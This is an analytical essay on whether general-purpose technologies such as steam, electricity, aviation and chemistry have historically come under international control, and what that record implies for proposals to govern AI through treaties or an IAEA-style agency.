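# General-purpose technologies and international control: the historical record and the case of AI

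## The claim that no general-purpose technology has been controlled, and what control means

A general-purpose technology is one that most sectors of the economy use, that engineers can keep improving for decades, and that makes invention in those sectors more productive. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples, and many policy writers now add artificial intelligence (AI). International control means any binding arrangement between states that limits who may have a technology or what anyone may do with it. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are the best-known cases.

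People who doubt that governments can agree on limits for AI often argue that no general-purpose technology has ever come under international control, so AI will not either. Whether the historical claim is true depends on what "control" means, since the word can cover anything from a shared table of radio frequencies to an outright ban.

### Who relies on the claim

The doubters are mostly responding to a proposal for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for a body of that scale, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has cited the IAEA as a guide. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe both appeals in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) and reject the model.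 They argue that AI has uses in every sector and that its makers depend on no scarce ingredient comparable to enriched uranium, so an agency would have nothing to ration. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) had already described AI as "the very opposite of nuclear weapons", because developers increasingly design it for mass use.

In a 2023 study for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer called a global regulatory authority unwise and unlikely to work because many countries would never give up algorithms that their adversaries were developing. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, described the mechanism behind that reluctance in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that nobody has to adopt a new technology, but once one group gains an advantage from it, military and economic competition pushes the rest to follow. Dodge and Hochberg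 (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, calling it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap. They say the AI model Claude largely drafted that passage. Instead of arms control, they want Washington to deny China chips and chipmaking tools.

The historical premise appears most plainly in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, a March 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, though he is arguing against domestic government control of AI companies, not against an international agency. He likens AI to industrialisation and writes that free societies never gave governments command of industry as a whole, but made rules for particular uses such as aerial bombing and chemical weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons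 for AI from nuclear history, and lists generality first among critics' objections to the comparison.

Supporters of a treaty answer that a precedent exists. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites eighty years of work to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. This precedent supports a treaty only to the extent that AI resembles nuclear technology, which sceptics deny. In their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also expect traditional arms control to fail for AI, but they don't attribute this to its generality. They argue that generality does not distinguish AI from nuclear and chemical technology, which states did manage to regulate.

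Several of the sceptics would accept some international rules. Patel wants bans on specific destructive uses, Thierer grants that global accords can help against some malicious uses, and Horowitz and Kahn favour standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications. So they need a narrower historical claim than that no general-purpose technology has been controlled.

### Four versions of the claim

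The slogan covers at least four different statements:

1. States have never banned a general-purpose technology outright.
2. States have never limited the development or possession of one.
3. States have never forbidden any use of one.
4. The major powers have never all agreed to control one.

The first claim, that no general-purpose technology has been banned, is the safest to make and the least useful. It follows from the second, since a ban is the most extreme limit on possession. But few proposals for an AI agency would ban AI altogether, so the absence of past bans would be little evidence of whether those proposals could succeed.

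The third version is the boldest, and there is already evidence against it. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, list agreements from 1868, 1899, 1907, 1922, 1930 and 1936 in which states restricted exploding and expanding bullets, poison gas, bombing from the air, submarines and warships. They read these as rules on particular applications of chemistry and the internal combustion engine, which are about as general as technologies get. Yet the same agreements support the second version, because governments did not try to stop the spread of chemistry or engines in any of them. Lamberth and Scharre write that a ban on all AI would resemble nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization".

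The fourth version is about who agreed to the limits, and a sceptic can combine it with any of the others. The combination that matters most for AI is with the second version, which gives the claim that the major powers have never jointly limited the development or possession of a general-purpose technology. Export bans by one bloc against another, and terms that victors imposed on a loser, are not counterexamples to this claim. Narrowing the claim in this way is fair, because an AI agency without the United States or China would be a different and much weaker institution.

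States also don't always keep the rules they adopt. Before the First World War, they had outlawed poison gas released from projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres, German troops released chlorine from canisters, which the wording technically allowed. Whether poison gas counts as a controlled use depends on the test. If adopting a rule is enough, it does, and the third version of the claim is false. If the rule also has to hold in wartime, each case has to be examined separately, and many fall between success and failure. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Lamberth and Scharre rank among the most effective agreements, has had violators. It is best to record separately whether states adopted a rule and whether it held.

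### Treaties, verification, dual-use goods and export controls

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it and, as a rule, no others. It seldom binds companies or citizens directly, so each government has to pass and enforce its own laws. The example most writers on AI use is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It came into force in 1970, and it has 191 parties, according to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. States that already had nuclear weapons promised not to transfer them or help others obtain them (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reproduces the wording), and the other parties promised not to acquire any. Treaty promises can also be conditional. Before they ratified the 1925 Geneva protocol on gas, Britain,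 France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if any one country broke it.

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear case, in which the NPT contains the commitments and the IAEA checks compliance. Inspectors also visit sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence services to verify the SALT and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties during the Cold War, and parties to the Outer Space Treaty have to let others visit any facility they build on the moon. All these arrangements depend on things that can be observed. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly notes that arms control in general has historically relied on visible things such as tests and quantities.

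Openness to inspection can reassure a rival, but it can also expose weaknesses that the rival could exploit. Lamberth and Scharre cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman for this trade-off. States could accept nuclear inspectors partly because, as Vaynman and Volpe explain, a visit to a power station revealed little about a country's conventional forces.

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. Nearly every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but many dual-use technologies are not general-purpose, and people on both sides of the AI debate use the terms interchangeably. Nuclear fission, for example, is used for both power and weapons, but it supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers, and has far fewer uses than electricity. A list of dual-use technologies that states have controlled therefore does not refute the claim that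 no general-purpose technology has been controlled. A speaker presenting a treaty proposal in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* concedes part of this point, granting that more powerful AI systems are also more dangerous, whereas nuclear weapons have a plainly dangerous purpose that people can distinguish from power generation.

An export control is a national law that one state can adopt alone. The government lists goods, software and technical data that nobody may send abroad without a licence, and officials refuse the licence for certain buyers or destinations. In October 2022 the United States imposed such controls on advanced AI chips headed for China. Because American firms dominate the market for chipmaking machines, the US government could also bar factories in other countries from using those machines to make such chips for Chinese customers.

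The method is weak when buyers have alternatives. Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear regime essentially an export cartel, and a cartel works only while its members hold something nobody else can supply. Otherwise, a control delays the target and gives it a reason to develop a substitute. Officials can also stop objects more easily than information. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) contrasts reactors, fuel and centrifuges, whose movement across borders is fairly easy to notice, with AI models, which are digital. A RAND study of how governments handled nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering likewise treats the difference between physical and non-physical assets as one of its main themes.

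### Six forms of international action

The table runs roughly from the weakest form to the strongest. The last column applies the definition of control given at the start.

| Form | What the participating states agree to do | Example | Control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical coordination | Follow common rules so that systems work across borders | Allocation of radio frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union | No |
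| Safety standards | Build and operate the technology to a common level of safety | Airliner standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization | No, as long as anyone who meets them may take part |
| Use restriction | Give up particular applications | The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons | Yes |
| Supply denial | Keep the technology from certain outsiders | The Missile Technology Control Regime | Yes, once members write the agreed limits into law |
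| Capability restriction | Limit developing or possessing the technology, whatever its purpose | The promise of most NPT parties to have no nuclear explosives | Yes |
| International ownership | Hand the dangerous parts of the technology to a common body | The Baruch Plan for atomic energy, 1946, never adopted | Yes |

Safety standards are the hardest to classify as either control or coordination. An airline that ignores them may be barred from foreign airports, which limits what it can do with its aircraft. This report treats them as coordination because they don't exclude any state or prohibit any purpose. If they count as control, aviation already refutes the claim that no general-purpose technology has been controlled. But sceptics would have little objection to this kind of control, since Horowitz and Kahn recommend the same kind of standards body for AI.

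The laser protocol is a narrow use restriction. It applies to lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and sets no limit on laser power, so surgeons and surveyors could keep using their lasers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the protocol as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology, but acknowledges that it is not worded to ensure that nobody ever tests such a device or makes one by accident. A treaty against superintelligent AI would have to ensure this, which would make it a capability restriction.

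Supply denial is hard to place on any single scale, because the members give up some sales while the target may lose the technology altogether. The missile regime is also an informal understanding with no legal force between its members, and each member binds its exporters through its own national law. When one state acts alone, as the United States did over chips in 2022, there is no agreement between states and hence no international control, however severe the effects. Dodge and Hochberg regard limits by treaty as hopeless but a broad denial of chips to China as workable, so they believe that a determined government can restrict AI and reject only restriction by consent.

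At the top of the scale there are mostly proposals. Hatz describes how American planners proposed, in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and then the Baruch Plan, that nations surrender atomic technology to an international organisation, which would control the raw materials and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) traces the idea to internationalists who, before the atomic bomb existed, wanted to remove aviation from government control and have an international air force keep the peace.

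Much of the disagreement about history comes from the difference between restricting a use and restricting a capability, which depends on what one calls "the technology". If the technology is the nuclear explosive, most NPT parties accepted a restriction on the capability, since they may not have such devices even to dig canals. If it is nuclear energy, the same parties gave up one application and kept the rest. Similarly, in chemistry, Vaynman and Volpe can say that states successfully regulated chemical technology, while Patel can say of the same convention that nobody ever regulated industry. A fair test of the claim has to settle how broadly to define a technology and then define AI just as broadly. An agreement against AI-designed pathogens would restrict a use of AI, while a cap on the computing power used to train any model would restrict the capability.

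States have repeatedly brought general-purpose technologies under international control, if control includes coordination and safety standards. Only a few contested cases, chiefly nuclear energy, might qualify under a narrower definition that requires every major power to accept restrictions on capability.

### Universal agreements, imposed limits and voluntary pledges

A near-universal treaty such as the NPT is the strongest evidence that rivals can accept limits, though universal membership does not mean equal terms. Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. In their view, the NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping further spread. Lamberth and Scharre observe that two superpowers could settle most Cold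 War arms control between themselves, and that more governments have to join the negotiations as a weapon spreads more widely.

The Treaty of Versailles in 1919 barred a defeated Germany from having an air force, tanks or submarines. Dodge and Hochberg count it among the failures of arms control, because other governments knew that Germany was violating the terms and lacked the will to respond. But the victors had written those terms, and Germany signed under threat of renewed war. The episode is therefore good evidence about how long victors will keep enforcing a settlement. It is much weaker evidence about whether strong states will restrain themselves, and would be even if the limits had held.

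Voluntary pledges, such as the US State Department's political declaration on military use of AI, fall outside the definition of control because they bind nobody. Lamberth and Scharre judge that such statements will not constrain other countries, though they may shape what those countries come to regard as normal. Excluding them is a weakness of the definition, since Lamberth and Scharre also find that legal status made little difference to whether restraint lasted. Armies broke binding rules on gas in the First World War. Yet Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet in that war without any treaty, and the Cold War superpowers held back on neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons by tacit understanding. Fear of retaliation in kind was a better predictor of restraint. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost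 always brought violations by the other, whatever the two had signed.

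## What economists mean by a general-purpose technology

Economists took up the idea of a general-purpose technology in the 1990s to explain how a few inventions could drive growth for whole eras. Most growth models of the time did not distinguish the arrival of the microprocessor from that of any other electronic device. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, argued that a handful of technologies in any period matter far more than the rest, and proposed three criteria for recognising them.

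### Three criteria

The first is pervasiveness. Many industries buy the technology as an input because it performs a basic function they all need. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg say this function was continuous rotary motion for the steam engine and the electric motor, and is binary logic for electronics. Few people could have guessed how widely either function would be used, for example that rotary motion would be used for sewing and polishing, or that binary logic could do the job of a car's carburettor.

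A general-purpose technology also has scope for improvement. Each drop in its price brings in industries that could not afford it before. An integrated circuit held a handful of components in the early 1960s, more than a hundred thousand in the early 1980s and a million by the early 1990s. From roughly the early 1970s to the early 1990s, the price of a kilobit of memory fell from over four dollars to less than one cent.

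The third criterion, innovational complementarities, is that progress in the general-purpose technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it, and that their inventions in turn make the technology more worthwhile to improve. This criterion separates a general-purpose technology from a product that merely sells everywhere, such as table salt.

### Why supplier and users both invest too little

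Bresnahan and Trajtenberg model one supplier and many application sectors, which are industries that use the technology as an input and do research of their own around it. Each sector chooses its own technological level, *T*, to maximise

π(*w*, *z*, *T*) − *C*(*T*)

where π is the sector's payoff, *w* is the price it pays for the general-purpose technology, *z* is the quality of that technology and *C* is the cost of the sector's research. The third criterion then becomes a condition on the payoff: ∂²π/∂*z*∂*T* > 0, so raising *T* is worth more when *z* is higher. The supplier chooses *z* in the same way, weighing its research costs against its profit on sales. Because better products downstream increase demand for the input, the supplier has more reason to improve quality when its customers are inventive.

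So research on each side encourages research on the other, but neither side receives the full benefit of its own work. Suppose an improvement would cost the supplier 10 and add 4 to the value produced in each of five application sectors, for a total gain of 20. If the supplier can capture only 40 per cent of that gain through its prices, it would earn 8 and lose 2, so it does not invest.

A higher price can persuade the supplier to invest but discourage the users. At 60 per cent the supplier earns 12 and goes ahead, and each sector keeps 1.6 of its 4. If each sector has to spend 1.8 on redesigning its products before it sees any gain, none of them will do so, and the improvement will go unused. In this example a share between 50 and 55 per cent would keep everyone investing. In the full model, where both sides choose how much research to do and not just whether to do it, no single price gives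 both of them the right incentive. A price equal to production cost gives the users the right incentive but leaves the supplier with nothing to pay for research. If the supplier could charge every customer the full value of the improvement, the users would have no reason to invent.

The sectors also affect one another. If two more join, the improvement is worth 28 and the supplier's 40 per cent comes to 11.2, which is enough for the project to go ahead. The first five sectors then benefit from newcomers they may never deal with. Benefits that go to someone other than the firm that produced them are called spillovers, and no sector considers them when deciding how much research to do.

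Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that without cooperation, the technology is worse than would be best for society, fewer sectors use it, and those that do invent less. This depends on the assumption that the supplier's share of the gain does not increase with quality, which they call plausible but do not prove. They suggest that binding research contracts would help, though every sector would prefer that another sign one. A large buyer willing to pay for components beyond the state of the art can also get innovation started. The US Defense Department did this for microelectronics in the 1950s and 1960s, as did the Bell System and IBM, so the buyer need not be a government.

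On this account, a limit on a general-purpose technology would reduce research in the application sectors as well as the supplier's sales. The model does not include harms from the technology, so it cannot show whether a limit would be worth these losses.

### The list of 24

The longest well-known list of general-purpose technologies, with 24 entries, comes from *Economic Transformations* (2005), by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. They require a technology to be a single recognisable thing, to start with much room for improvement and eventually be used across the economy, to have many different uses, and to create many spillovers. Electric power is their model case. Its users pay for the current but not for all the other techniques it makes possible.

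| Period | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Prehistory and antiquity | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
| Middle Ages to 16th century | Water wheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing |
| Late 18th and 19th centuries | Steam engine, factory system, railways, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity |
| 20th century | Automobile, airplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology |
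| 21st century | Nanotechnology |

Three of these (the factory system, mass production and lean production) are ways of organising work. AI is not on the list, although later versions often include it. Nuclear energy is missing too, but the economist Vernon Ruttan included it among six general-purpose technologies that owed much to American military spending.

Other economists use shorter lists, some with only two or three entries since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and, more doubtfully, information technology. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, looked at an earlier list by Lipsey and his co-authors and worried that "the concept may be getting out of hand". They suspected that history had not been long enough for so many separate revolutions, and that some of the listed technologies were branches of more fundamental ones.

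This disagreement affects the claim that no general-purpose technology has ever come under international control. The short list provides at most three cases, which is very little evidence for a law of history. The long list has more, but the first seven are ancient, and no modern treaty could have restricted them when they were new. It also includes technologies that complicate the claim, such as the airplane and biotechnology, because states have tried to limit their military uses.

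### Electricity and the delay in productivity

A technology can have the characteristics of a general-purpose technology for decades before its effects appear in economic statistics. Computers were spreading through American offices in the 1980s while productivity growth stayed low, and the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity figures. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that productivity growth had also stayed low while electricity was spreading. He returned to the comparison with later data in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

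Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations for electric lighting in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors made up well under 0.5 per cent of the mechanical power capacity in American manufacturing. According to David, the electrified share was about 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904. It was just over half in 1919. According to Devine (1983), motors provided about 78 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery by 1929.

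Total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital, followed the later part of this curve. David and Wright report that in American manufacturing it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929.

David's explanation starts with the layout of the factory. A steam engine drove its machines through overhead shafts and belts, and the machines that needed the most power had to stand closest to it. An owner whose steam- or water-powered plant still worked had no good reason to scrap it. Many owners added electric motors, each turning a section of the old shafting for a group of machines. This arrangement, called group drive, saved some energy and left the factory largely unchanged.

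The larger gains came when firms built new plants where every machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, the buildings could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them and alter one department without shutting down the rest. Utility power also became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because state regulation had freed utilities from town governments and let them build regional networks.

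David and Wright have reasonably good evidence that the productivity surge of the 1920s had causes common to most of manufacturing. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which would be odd if the cause were a few inventions in a few trades. Industries that switched more of their power to electricity also tended to get more output from their capital. But mass immigration from Europe ended in the same decade. Real hourly wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, and firms hired more selectively and kept workers for longer. David and Wright think electrification and these changes in the labour market both mattered and strengthened each other, so the surge does not measure the effect of electricity alone.

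Electricity may not have produced a delayed surge in productivity elsewhere, either. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost to productivity from the spread of electric power. If even electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology, did not produce a long delay followed by a surge in most of these countries, we cannot assume that AI will.

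David estimated that computers had spread about as far through American business by the late 1980s as electricity had through American factories by 1900. He expected a recovery in productivity, but wrote that nothing guaranteed one. His argument means that we can learn little about an invention's eventual importance from weak productivity figures a few years after it appears. But anyone can make the same argument for a technology that will never raise productivity, because its early figures would look the same.

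### Whether the label is too loose

The economic historian Alexander Field doubted that the concept was useful. He pointed out in 2011 that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin can have very large effects, while one with many uses, such as the felt-tipped pen, can have hardly any. He asked what the label added to the plainer idea of a historically important innovation. He also questioned whether steam, electricity and information technology had enough in common to belong in one category. And he argued that theorists had wrongly credited the dynamo with the success of electric power, when the critical invention was the steam turbine.

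Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a review published in 2018, answer Field and replace their earlier criteria with six characteristics. A general-purpose technology

- develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies;
- makes many later inventions possible;
- contributes to social, political and economic change;
- has no close substitutes;
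- has a wide range of applications;
- begins in a crude form and becomes more complex.

The felt-tipped pen is not a general-purpose technology, because other pens and pencils do its job. The cotton gin could have had large effects without being one, because the theory does not limit large effects to general-purpose technologies. The reply to the differences among the three histories is that every theory leaves out differences, just as economists talk about monopolies and competitive markets even though real industries lie on a continuum between the two.

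They concede more about the dynamo, accepting that their 2005 book seems to put too much weight on its invention in 1867. They now define a general-purpose technology as an evolving body of knowledge about how to do something, so no single machine or date can represent it. The computer, for example, was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but there was no obvious moment when it became one. They still reject Field's alternative and treat the steam turbine as a separate technology that complemented electricity.

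Economists also disagree about whether the definition should include large economic effects. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, reserve the term for a new method "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact". Bekar and colleagues leave economic effects out, so that researchers can ask when such technologies produce them. Their example is the laser, which astronomers, shops and hospitals all use, but which fitted into the existing economy without much upheaval. On this view, Ristuccia and Solomou's findings are evidence against the theories that predicted a surge, not against calling electricity a general-purpose technology.

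Bekar and colleagues also reject a test by Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas, who counted how widely later patents cited patents for electrical inventions and found electricity less general than chemistry. Patents for televisions and computers do not normally cite electricity as something they depend on, so the count leaves out most of what electricity made possible. This is a convincing objection to the patent test, but Bekar and colleagues also argue that failing to find the six characteristics in a technology never quite proves that it lacks them, because later research might find them. That makes it easy to call a technology general-purpose and almost impossible to show that it isn't.

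Their own lists partly support Field's complaint. Lasers were on the 1998 list, were not among the 24 technologies listed in 2005, and qualified again in 2018. The concept has been useful for building growth models, where it only has to describe a type of technology. But the historical claim that no general-purpose technology has ever come under control requires a clearer definition of which technologies count.

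### How AI measures up

The Economist's *The AI boom* was an early attempt to apply Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria to AI. It concluded that AI met all three because businesses were adopting it widely, it seemed to be improving daily, and researchers were increasingly using it in their work.

Improvement is the easiest of these characteristics to accept. The best evidence for it is the change over several years in the cost of a fixed level of performance, the same kind of measure as the figures for memory chips. Test scores are less reliable, because developers can train a model on material like the test.

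How pervasive AI appears depends on what one counts. A survey that asks whether a firm uses AI at all will show high adoption well before AI changes how firms work. Factories with group drive had electric motors but few of their benefits, and a company where staff use a chatbot to edit emails may be in a similar position. More informative measures are the share of an industry's tasks that depends on AI and whether firms have reorganised around it.

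The third criterion, complementarity, is the hardest to meet: the technology must make invention more productive in the industries that buy it. A drug company's use of AI in its laboratories is not enough unless it lets the same research budget produce more or better drugs. Experiments in which programmers or office workers finish a set task faster measure the productivity of labour instead, which any good tool can raise. Faster research at AI companies using their own systems would not meet the criterion either, because those companies produce the technology rather than buy it.

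The 2018 characteristics add a requirement that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes, and AI may not yet meet it. Bekar and colleagues suggest imagining that electricity disappeared and counting the products that would become impossible. The answer is less clear for AI. People or older software could still do many of the tasks AI now does, though more slowly and at greater expense. Some tasks at the scale of the internet or modern biology, however, would have no practical alternative.

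AI may be a new general-purpose technology or the latest stage of an old one. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's scheme, the dominant technology is semiconductors, and AI would be one of the sectors that apply binary logic. But AI also supplies an input to other industries, which build their own inventions on it, so it can be both an application sector and a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues allow for such overlaps and note that computers and electricity make robotics and biotechnology possible.

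On balance, AI is a strong candidate for a general-purpose technology. It is clearly improving and has an unusually wide range of possible uses, but it is harder to establish how much it raises the productivity of research in other industries. For the debate about control, it may be enough that governments expect AI to become general-purpose, since they will weigh what they would lose by giving it up.

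### Danger, dual use and "general-purpose AI"

None of these definitions refers to danger. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg exclude it from their model by assuming that whatever raises an application sector's payoff raises social welfare in step. A sector that profited by harming outsiders would break that assumption. They address underinvestment, and all their remedies aim to increase investment. Classifying AI as a general-purpose technology therefore helps show what society could lose by restricting it, but not how much harm it could do. General-purpose technologies can range from fairly harmless, like the printing press (although some of the governments that licensed printers would have considered it harmful), to very dangerous, as biotechnology may be.

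A technology's generality is also a poor guide to whether states can forbid particular uses of it. If lasers are a general-purpose technology, as the 2018 review holds, then the protocol on blinding laser weapons restricts one use of such a technology.

A dual-use technology, unlike a general-purpose one, need not keep improving or lead to other inventions. A gyroscope that can steer either an airliner or a missile is dual-use, but it has not reorganised the economy. Export officials care whether a technology is dual-use because a product sold for civilian use could end up in a weapon, but economists studying growth have no particular reason to ask.

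"General-purpose AI" is a legal term for a kind of product. The European Union's AI Act applies it to a model that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. A new model could meet that test before it had any customers, whereas a general-purpose technology has to spread through the economy. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins falls outside the legal term, but it is part of AI in the economists' sense and a good example of how AI can help other fields invent. The Act addresses danger separately, through a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" whose makers have extra duties. A treaty that used the Act's term would cover certain models but leave out much of the general-purpose technology.

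## Which general-purpose technologies have been restricted: a survey of the record

Governments have agreed to limit weapons built with many modern general-purpose technologies, but they have hardly ever limited the technologies themselves. The table shows the strongest international control for each technology. All its rows except industrial chemistry come from Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list of 24. Chemistry can reasonably be included because chemical firms sell inputs to nearly every branch of manufacturing, and it is also the subject of the most thorough treaty in the table.

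| Technology | Strongest international control | What it limits or limited | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 | Warships, most of them steam-driven | Expired at the end of 1936 |
| Railways | None; shared rules for freight and track | Nothing | Coordination only |
| Electricity | None; shared technical standards | Nothing | Coordination only |
| Internal combustion engine | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | Tanks and other armoured vehicles in Europe | Russia has left; NATO members have suspended it |
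| Aircraft | Imposed: ban on aircraft manufacture in Germany after 1919. Agreed: the 1990 treaty | All aircraft; later, combat aircraft in Europe | Ban ended in 1922; treaty as above |
| Industrial chemistry | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical weapons, with inspection of civilian plants | In force |
| Computing | Export controls agreed among groups of states | Sales of advanced equipment to outsiders | A looser arrangement continues |
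| Internet | Cybercrime conventions | Acts such as breaking into computers | In force among their parties |
| Biotechnology | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | In force, without inspectors |

The entries for steam and the internal combustion engine are weak counterexamples, because negotiators limited warships and tanks but not boilers or engines. The *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (League of Nations, 1933), which Britain proposed at the Geneva Disarmament Conference, defined a tank as an armed and fully armoured vehicle for crossing broken ground and set a maximum weight of 16 tons. It would not have restricted a farm tractor with the same engine.

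Perry World House sorts a similar list by physical effect. It argues that states have sometimes written binding treaties for technologies that destroy things directly, such as aircraft and toxic chemicals, but have cooperated only informally on the internet and the radio spectrum and have reached no agreement on automation. This is roughly right for weapons but understates cooperation on other technologies, because radio regulations and cybercrime conventions bind the states that join them.

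### German aviation after 1919

After the First World War, the Allies came close to shutting down a whole general-purpose technology in one country. The Treaty of Versailles abolished Germany's air force, and Article 201 also banned making or importing aircraft, aircraft engines or their parts in Germany for six months, with no exception for civil aircraft (US State Department, *Air clauses*). According to the US State Department's *Aerial navigation*, the Allies extended the ban, saying that Germany had not handed over all its military equipment, and German firms could not build and trade again until May 1922.

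Germany's civil aircraft industry still had to follow nine rules that Allied officials had written to distinguish civil aircraft from military ones, and a special committee supervised it. The rules mostly capped performance, such as speed and load, because a good airliner could carry bombs. Germany and five of the victors signed an agreement in May 1926, listed by the UK Parliament as the *Protocol constituting an Agreement for the application of Article 198* (1926), and the performance limits on civil aircraft ended. The ban on a German air force remained, but German pilots were already training secretly in the Soviet Union, and Germany announced its new air force in 1935.

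The Allied occupation of Japan went further after 1945, barring Japanese firms from manufacturing aircraft of any kind until 1952. Both cases are real capability restrictions on a general-purpose technology, and they show that such restrictions are physically possible for a few years, though both were imposed on countries that had just lost a war.

### The plan to internationalise civil aviation

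In the early 1930s several governments considered agreeing to put aviation under common control. Many people in Britain believed that the next war would open with a "knock-out blow" from the air that could kill huge numbers of civilians and force a surrender within weeks. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the House of Commons in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". In the same speech he spoke favourably of abolishing all air forces and placing civil aviation under international control (Holman, 2009, *World police for world peace*).

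The two ideas went together because of the airliner. If every state scrapped its bombers, the state with the largest airline would have the largest reserve of makeshift ones. The French delegation at Geneva set out a solution in April 1932, in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932):

- International unions of states would own all transport aircraft above a certain size.
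- International companies would fly the routes, with pilots and managers from the member states.
- States would forbid the building or possession of larger aircraft outside the unions.
- The League of Nations could requisition the unions' aircraft at any time, and no member state could.

The French left the size limit blank. They also conceded in a footnote that limits on weight and volume might not be enough to stop military use, and that engine power might need a limit as well.

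Private schemes were more ambitious. One would have given every aircraft and aerodrome in the world to a single corporation, World Airways, which could draw no more than a tenth of its staff from any one country. The Labour politician Philip Noel-Baker designed a League air force of a thousand aircraft, which he thought would cost £20 million a year, or a fifth of what European states then spent on their own air forces. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) describes other proposals that would have transferred bombers and large airliners to the League and left states with only light aircraft.

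Britain preferred supervision to common ownership. Its draft convention of March 1933 capped the six largest air powers at 500 military aircraft each and assigned a permanent commission to plan the abolition of those that remained. Abolition would depend on "the effective supervision of civil aviation". If supervision proved impossible, the commission would work out the minimum number of aircraft each country needed.

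None of this came into force. The usual explanation is that France wanted security guarantees first, while Germany wanted equal rights in armaments. The British draft allowed Germany an army of 200,000, as many soldiers as France could keep at home, but did not offer it equality in the air. According to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the draft would have left Germany with no war aircraft. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference adjourned the following June.

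But the aviation plan was in trouble before the Germans left. Britain presented its draft on 16 March 1933, and the conference's Air Commission held its last meeting the next day, according to an answer in Hansard (1936), the British parliamentary record. Two weeks later Argentina, Canada, Japan and the United States declared that international control of civil aviation was unacceptable outside Europe. The foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, reported this to Parliament (Hansard, 1934) and added that he knew of no other government that had rejected the idea outright; the others had not agreed to it because there was no practical scheme.

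The objectors had different reasons. The American delegate had argued in February that his country's geographical position made control neither feasible nor desirable (*Regulation of Aviation*, Papers Past). Because of its size, the United States had more to lose than Belgium from putting its long-distance airlines under a committee's control. Britain wanted to keep bombing rebels in its empire, and its draft would have abolished aerial bombing "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". J.M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, objected on constitutional grounds that the League would have to become a superstate before it could command an international air force.

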